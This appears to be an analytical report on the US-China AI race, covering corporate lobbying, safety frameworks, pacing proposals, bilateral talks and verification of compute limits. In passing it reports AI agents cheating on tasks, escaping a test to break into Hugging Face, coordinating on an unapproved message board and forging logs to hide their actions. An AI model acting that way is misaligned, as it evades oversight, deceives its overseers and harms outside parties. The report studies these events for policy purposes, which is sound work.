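Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025) has the same date and asks for much the same things, including federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It criticizes policymakers for paying "disproportionate attention" to AI's risks, and proposes that a developer's home government test a model once and that other countries accept the result. But it names China only in a passage about patents, so Google evidently wanted preemption regardless of the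 Chinese threat. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* makes a similar point about OpenAI and Meta, which cited the Chinese company DeepSeek in support of policies they had sought before it was widely known.

Mark Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that any policy that slowed American AI releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, and that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any specific issue in AI's development. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

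The case for urgency in Zuckerberg's essay is mostly commercial, because it rests on customers wanting the most advanced model, which makes even a two-month lead valuable. That applies to Meta's competition with Google as much as to America's with China, and it does not show that a country becomes less secure if its companies release a model a month later. Zuckerberg also concedes that when American developers are more than a few months ahead, spending longer on new risks may be safer. Instead of a fixed review period, he proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that the government can start fixing vulnerable software before the models are released.

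Zuckerberg worries more about one company or government controlling superintelligence than about the other dangers people discuss. Platformer objects that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg's essay does discuss control, but competition limits the safeguards he can offer. He writes that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not give its AI substantial compute for this will fall behind. Meta would therefore take part, while keeping most of its compute for tasks that people choose. By this reasoning, companies must let AI improve itself to stay in business, even though this is the activity most likely to lead to loss of control.

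The companies agree that America must lead, but draw different conclusions about trade:

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep strict limits on China and loosen them for more friendly countries | Sells AI services around the world |
| Google, 2025 | Avoid chip rules that burden American cloud providers | Is a cloud provider |
| Nvidia | Oppose the controls, because America wins by sharing its technology | Sells the chips |
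| Anthropic | Tighten the controls | Competes with Chinese developers |
| Meta, 2026 | Keep chip controls, but allow foreign open-weight models and learning from other companies' models | Plans to release open-weight models |

Each position may be sincerely held, and some may be right. But if the same premise can support both tighter and looser controls, a government needs other evidence to choose between them.

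### Companies as power brokers

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote the policies it favors. Lu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, compares what companies said in testimony, advertisements and lobbying papers with the rules, contracts and government posts that they or their allies obtained.

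The earliest example of a company citing competition with China to argue against regulation is from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran television advertisements about the race with China.

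Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The influence extends to who makes policy. Under President Biden, advisers who thought AGI might arrive soon favoured chip controls, and some came from institutes with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. President Trump's advisers had closer ties to investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and several of them doubted that AGI was near. They wanted to win by selling American technology around the world. Talk of a race continued despite the change in advisers and policy.

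This kind of history is good at showing who benefits from an argument, but it cannot show how much the argument achieved. Palantir might have won its contracts without mentioning China. Collecting cases in which companies invoked China also leaves out those in which they did not, such as most of Google's submission. Lu accepts that some advocates believe what they say, and discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

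A separate study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), supports part of the finding. It analysed the themes of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries.

### Whom American companies are racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. Much of the evidence in 2025 fitted this argument. OpenAI itself described DeepSeek's R1 as "at best on par with several US models". Zuckerberg's point about a two-month advantage also applies first to the American companies whose models are closest to each other.

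Chinese competition has affected at least one American company's release schedule. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI and Google models on Artificial Analysis's index. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned that cheaper Chinese models threaten their market, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection*.

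It would be better to look at how a company's testing changes after a competitor releases a model. If American companies shorten their tests after American releases but not after Chinese ones, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about which pressure matters most for safety. Checking this would require the start and end dates of each model's testing, which companies rarely publish in full.

### Rivals in the safety frameworks

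Frontier developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards those abilities require. By 2025, the frameworks of all three leading American companies included provisions for the case where a competitor is less careful, though the conditions differed.

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk,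 and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company's adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

None of these clauses requires the rival to be Chinese. A careless American company could trigger them just as easily.

The clauses rest on the idea that one company's precautions achieve little if a similar model is available without them. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already download a model that writes working attacks, a second model of the same quality may add little to the danger. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because every additional system is another chance of failure. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about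 9.6%. Each developer might consider its own contribution small, but the combined risk is almost five times that of a single developer.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival prevents safeguards from collapsing completely, since two companies with the same rule cannot both relax their safeguards in response to each other. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower theirs.

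### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough under its own policy, whether or not other companies paused too. It removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

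Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If it stopped and its competitors did not, AI would still develop dangerous abilities at about the same time, and Anthropic would lose revenue, staff and influence over how others handled them. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep also offers little protection and may give false comfort.

There is also a good case for keeping the promise to pause. It was most useful when pausing would be costly because competitors were close, which is the situation Anthropic now gives as its reason for dropping it. A company that paused would also give governments strong evidence of danger, since it would be giving up money to act on what it had found. Competitors that had pointed to Anthropic's ambition as a reason to hurry would lose that reason.

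In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the dropped commitments. The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they did not all want the same remedy.

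Anthropic's two seemingly inconsistent decisions in February had different effects on its position in the race. It lost customers over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the limits did not slow its research. A pause would have stopped that research. This suggests that safety limits are more likely to survive competition when a company can keep them and still build its next model.

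### What measures of safety effort show

Researchers would need to track staffing, compute and testing time over several years to find out whether competition reduces safety work. Only pieces of this information are public, such as OpenAI's failure to keep its promise of 20% of its compute for work on controlling superintelligence, and an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts may be true, because automated tests can cover more cases in less time but may miss unexpected problems that a person would find after weeks of use.

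The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, an independent rating of AI companies, gave none of them an overall grade above C+ in either its July or December 2025 edition. The grades depend on how reviewers weigh published policies against actual practice, and a company can improve its grade by publishing more. The institute is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but its criteria are public.

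Tests of how models behave avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
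| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google has both a fairly good result and the worst one in the table, so a single score for a company can mislead. The tracker also measures only one kind of behaviour at one point in time. It does not show how much work went into preventing cheating, or whether a company would have done more without competitors.

An outside rating based on public products would also miss a company's unreleased models, which may be more dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

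### The turn towards pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fudenberg and Koh counted more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists by late September.

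That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT" (The Irish Times, *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI*, 2026).

In November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a plan for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait targets the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion by giving people time to examine each model before it shapes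 its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

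Such limits need a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise, takes little compute to measure, and tends to improve as developers train larger models on more text.

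In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days later, Kaplan gave Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could make its model much better at hacking or research this way while keeping its perplexity within the agreed limit. That would be especially bad for safety, because models also learn to cheat through this kind of training.

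The proposals ask very different things of China:

| Proposal | Who would act first | What it would need from China |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US government | Cooperation on tools, if they are to work across borders |
| Amodei's call, September | American companies | Nothing at first, but restraint if the slowdown lasts |
| Amodei's legislation, November | US Congress | Nothing legally, though Chinese progress would limit how long America was willing to wait |
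| OpenAI's limits, November | Developers that agree | Chinese developers' agreement by the time they approach a limit |

The last column matters because a wait could use up much of the American lead. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December would shrink to between 3 and 33 days. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the new model's help and Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy. But a wait after every model generation would be hard to maintain politically without some matching restraint from China.

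OpenAI's limits would be easier for China to accept at first, because they would bind the leader before anyone else. A Chinese company could sign and continue at full speed until it neared the same limit. This would help it catch up, so Americans who want their country to stay ahead may object to the proposal even if they share OpenAI's fears.

### Protection from competitors

Some critics think the companies want rules that keep competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The Washington Examiner article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are presenting a market problem as a national one when they warn about cheap Chinese models. The Daily Wire makes a similar charge against an Anthropic policy paper, describing its testing mandates and reporting duties as a way to secure the company's market position.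 According to the Daily Wire, the paper proposes that the United States first build a strict safety regime at home and then negotiate with China from that position.

As with the charge of regulatory capture, much depends on the rule. A wait that applied only to models much stronger than their predecessors would mainly delay the leaders and give followers time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. Their model has only two firms, however, so it does not cover whether the two would also keep out a third.

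If leading companies agree to slow product development without a law requiring it, they can also use the agreement to keep prices high. A government could reduce this risk by approving the agreement only for dangerous training and publishing its terms.

### Building what they warn about

A simpler objection is that company leaders could stop. O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, complains that people who issue warnings never seem able to name a project or company that someone could shut down. This is a fair criticism of many general warnings, but a less fair one of the November proposals. Amodei's proposal would let a government block a particular training run, and the Center for AI Safety's statement named a company.

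Companies usually answer, as Anthropic did when explaining why it dropped its promise, that stopping alone would not help. As the trust dilemma shows, someone can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first without contradiction. But this answer is also the race argument with "another company" in place of "China", and any company can use it as long as it has a competitor.

A company's sincerity about safety is easier to judge by what it does when a precaution would barely reduce its lead. For example, it can let outside evaluators examine its unreleased models, report how much compute it uses for safety and publish the results of tests that went badly. In October 2026, without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

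## US-China talks on AI risk, and how an agreement could be checked

A US law could make American AI companies slow down together, but it could not bind their Chinese competitors. That would take an agreement between the two governments. They first held official talks on AI in May 2024. In 2026 their presidents agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, by President Trump's account, joint guardrails. None of this limits how capable an AI system either country may build. If the two governments did agree on a limit, each would want to check that the other was keeping it.

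### Four meetings and two accounts of each

The governments have mostly described the results in separate statements, which often differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks | What would follow |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the governments | The agenda |
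| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and the term "super intelligence" | A continued dialogue, the channel, and AI under human control | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Joint guardrails, and humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" | What the guardrails are |

China was reluctant at first to discuss AI risk with the United States. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on the issue under President Biden recalls getting "essentially a cold shoulder" from Beijing. Chinese officials disliked the export controls and the growing competition over AI. They later came round, partly because the world expected the two countries to lead and partly because the officials saw little downside in talking.

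The Geneva meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reports a Chinese statement that August pointing to a second round, but none took place in the next two years. Still, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with leading to the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The table's descriptions of the meeting come from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

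The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the new dialogue without giving its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He ranked the talks among the visit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment. But the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May refers to deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that the official accounts said little about AI.

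### The incident channel

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

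On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House published the agreement late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the agreement's main points: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange by November, and a separate bilateral channel for incidents. CBS News reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

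The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat one government's summary as a joint text. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and learn from each other instead of guarding against each other.

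Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and start breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and suspect an intelligence agency. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the laboratory notices that its agents have escaped and tells the government. The official who makes the call must know enough to explain what happened, and the Chinese official must have some reason to believe the explanation, since a government that really had attacked the port would also call it an accident.

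The caller could offer evidence, such as the laboratory's logs. But the logs might reveal the software flaw that the agents used, which would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. The logs might also be false. According to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, OpenAI's agents tried to forge logs to hide what they had done in July.

It is also unclear which officials each side should contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies with a role in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China. China divides the work among at least as many agencies. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls part of this problem an "expertise-authority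 gap", in which companies and universities understand the newest models but officials have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building a crisis mechanism from there.

### The guardrails of November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced that they had agreed on joint guardrails but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

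These positions don't quite contradict each other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreement between two governments that leaves each free to run its own laboratories would fit this policy, but inspections by an international body would not.

The only guardrail that anyone has described concerns military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is narrower than his statement that humans should be involved in any military decision, because it covers only major actions, and somebody has to decide which those are. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement, and in the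 same interview called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Scientists and go-betweens

Unofficial meetings continued through the years when the governments did not talk about AI. Diplomats call these meetings Track II if only private experts attend, and Track 1.5 if officials also attend. The longest-running AI dialogue is probably the one between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, which began in October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

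Scientists have gone further than officials. In July 2025 leading Chinese and international researchers met in Shanghai and signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines (things no AI system should be able or allowed to do) and for research into systems that are safe by design. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials on the same trip. That October, participants in a digital economy dialogue organised by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) discussed proposals for more contact between the governments.

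People who attend these meetings also carry messages. Chen reports that before the September talks, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd attended a Track 1.5 meeting on guardrails in Beijing in late August.

Private experts can discuss ideas that would commit a government if an official raised them, but they cannot make either government do anything. They also need to be able to meet, and to speak freely if they are to be much help in finding out how careful the other country is. Xiao complains that opportunities for direct contact have become scarce, and argues that researchers should be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel difficult or cause political and reputational trouble for themselves and their employers.

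### Why safety came back

The 2026 incidents are the most dramatic explanation. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity test. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Reuters also found that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a bulletin board.

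The incidents gave both countries a reason to talk. American AI agents had crossed a border without anyone ordering them to, and they could have crossed into China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Hugging Face's chief executive told the United Nations Security Council that his team had used an open model from China to defend itself because closed American models refused to help. In the week before Chen's report, China's internet regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

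But the incidents can't have been the original cause, because the presidents agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Chinese experts also proposed channels for reporting AI incidents that month. AI Safety in China quotes Xiao, who wanted "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wanted crisis communication and early warning. The July attack probably made an existing proposal urgent.

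Fear of misuse by others fits the May agreement better. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, and that Bessent had warned of attacks on American banks. Misuse is also the easiest danger for rivals to discuss, because both governments want to keep hackers and terrorists from using AI and neither has to admit that its own laboratories are unsafe.

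But the two governments' motives were only partly shared, because each also wanted to restrain the other's models. According to Chen's sources, American officials worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos, and wanted to raise the copying of American models. A blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries.

Trade bargaining helps explain the timing. The September announcement came with a pledge to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion worth of goods (Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)), and Chinese officials wanted the AI talks to be a major result of the summit. Leaders trying to keep a trade truce need things to announce, and an AI dialogue requires little of them.

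If safety had been mainly a source of leverage, we might expect someone to have traded it for advanced chips. Chip controls hardly came up in May, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes partly to China's push to make its own chips. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's top requests in September, but Washington tightened them in November and the talks continued. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy. Beijing may therefore be less interested in a safety-for-chips deal than many Americans assume.

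The most likely explanation is that fear of misuse restarted the talks, the runaway agents gave negotiators a concrete task, and the trade truce gave both presidents a reason to announce something. This is an inference from dates and public remarks, since neither government has published its deliberations.

### Safety in parallel

Analysts who want the talks to reduce danger disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Matt Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes precautions at home because its own security requires them, whatever the other does. The two would also tell each other about new threats and share some methods for detecting and reducing dangerous AI abilities. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

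Sharing tests for dangerous abilities is risky because a good test may show how to build the ability. Sheehan would weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Where the tradeoff is less favorable, officials could discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the technical details.

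Sheehan thinks the US and China could learn from each other. American researchers know more about testing frontier models, but China has four years of experience in registering and testing AI products, and Sheehan judges that its rules did not dramatically slow innovation. This is also relevant to the race argument, because it suggests that compulsory testing is compatible with rapid progress, at least when the tests mostly cover what models say.

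The plan does not require trust, because technical questions can test what officials say. A Chinese official who claims to take a danger "very seriously" may be lying, but a few hours of such questions usually reveal whether anyone has worked on it. Without this contact, each side is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. Sheehan also rejects trading American chips for Chinese safety measures, arguing that a government that does safety work only as a concession will do it badly.

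MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings make a similar case in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They would limit the talks to hacking, weapons and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They also want technical experts to take part alongside senior officials, partly because of how the Geneva meeting stalled.

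Safety in parallel is limited to precautions that a state would take alone. A government will test for biological weapons knowledge whether or not its rival does, but it is much less likely to halt a promising training run for six months while its rival continues. In a trust dilemma, halting is the precaution that matters most, and a state that knows its rival has good tests still does not know whether the rival would stop after a bad result. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach "might well prove insufficient" and would need to change quickly if so.

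### A binding limit, or more time for a rival

Others want the governments to discuss limits now. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to put a slowdown on the September agenda. That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described three steps to the Security Council. Countries would begin with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system.

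The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter. It drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing, monitor even small groups of advanced chips, and ban some research. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist.

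Sceptics think China would use any talks to gain time. Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" on export controls would change its calculations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, hold off new controls and give China more time.

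This suspicion is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what the United States gives up. An exchange of testing methods does not slow any American company, and the November chip rule shows that Washington can talk and tighten controls in the same week. The suspicion matters much more for a limit on development, because the follower could secretly build a stronger model while the leader waited. China would have the same worry about American laboratories whose best models no outsider has seen. Supporters of a limit therefore need to show that each side could detect cheating before it made a decisive difference.

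### Following one training run

Most proposals would check computing, which is easier to track than algorithms or data. Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model without the consent of both. A company wants to train one with 50,000 chips of the H200 class. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the time needed to reach the limit is

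10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The company first declares the cluster, listing its chips by serial number and giving their location, owner and purpose. Inspectors compare the list with the factories' and sellers' records. They can also look for undeclared clusters. A cluster this size draws about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the servers and cooling, so power bills and satellite images should reveal it.

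The second check confirms that the chips are where the company says. A trusted server sends each chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from within 400 kilometres. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. The chip tracking that American lawmakers want could use the same technique.

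Inspectors then visit, and they need to check only a random sample of the chips. If the company has secretly moved 1,000 of the 50,000 chips elsewhere, checking 150 serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Finally, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, because the same cluster could train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model as it trains. The company would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, which would commit the company to that version without revealing its contents. Inspectors could later choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them on a computer they trust. If the company had described its training falsely, a repeated stretch would not reproduce the next snapshot.

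*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six at once, so no single check has to be perfect. But Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools.

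### How a cheat could get past the checks

The checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Governments are unsure how many Nvidia chips smugglers have moved, and the United States cannot count the chips that Chinese factories make. China would be equally unsure about secret American government clusters. At the price assumed earlier, the money involved in the Megaspeed affair was enough to buy 200,000 chips. An owner who hid 5% of that number, or 10,000 chips, could pass the limit in less than ten months using 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use.

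Better algorithms make it easier every year to secretly evade a limit on computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a secret project would need only about an eighth as much computing to match the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

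| Hidden chips | Time to match the model today | Time after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 36 days |
| 2,000 | About 4 years | 181 days |

A fixed limit would therefore permit stronger and stronger models, and the number of hidden chips that inspectors could safely miss would keep shrinking. The governments could lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would need another negotiation and restrict more ordinary commercial work. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets a low limit from the start for this reason. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to exceed that limit.

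A developer could also follow the rules as written and still defeat their purpose. It could split one large training run into several smaller ones, each starting from the model the last one produced, unless the limit applied to their total. Inspectors who watched only the traffic between chips might also miss reinforcement learning, because a model in this kind of training spends most of its time attempting tasks, which looks from outside much like serving customers.

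A company or government may refuse the checks to protect trade secrets. Inspectors need the model, the code and the data to repeat part of a training run, and an American company would not hand these to Chinese inspectors, nor a Chinese company to American ones. Inspectors could do the work in a sealed facility where a computer reports only whether the results match. But both countries would have to trust that computer, and each would suspect the other of hiding something in its chips or software. Armed forces would probably demand an exemption for their clusters, which would then be the best place to cheat. A full list of data centres would also help a government planning to sabotage them.

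Verification can be useful without finding every hidden chip, as long as it detects violations early enough for the other side to respond. Cheating with 10,000 hidden chips would take months and require skilled staff, any of whom could expose it. A limit would be easiest to verify while few illegal chips exist and a dangerous model still needs a huge cluster, so each year of delay makes verification harder.

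### What to measure

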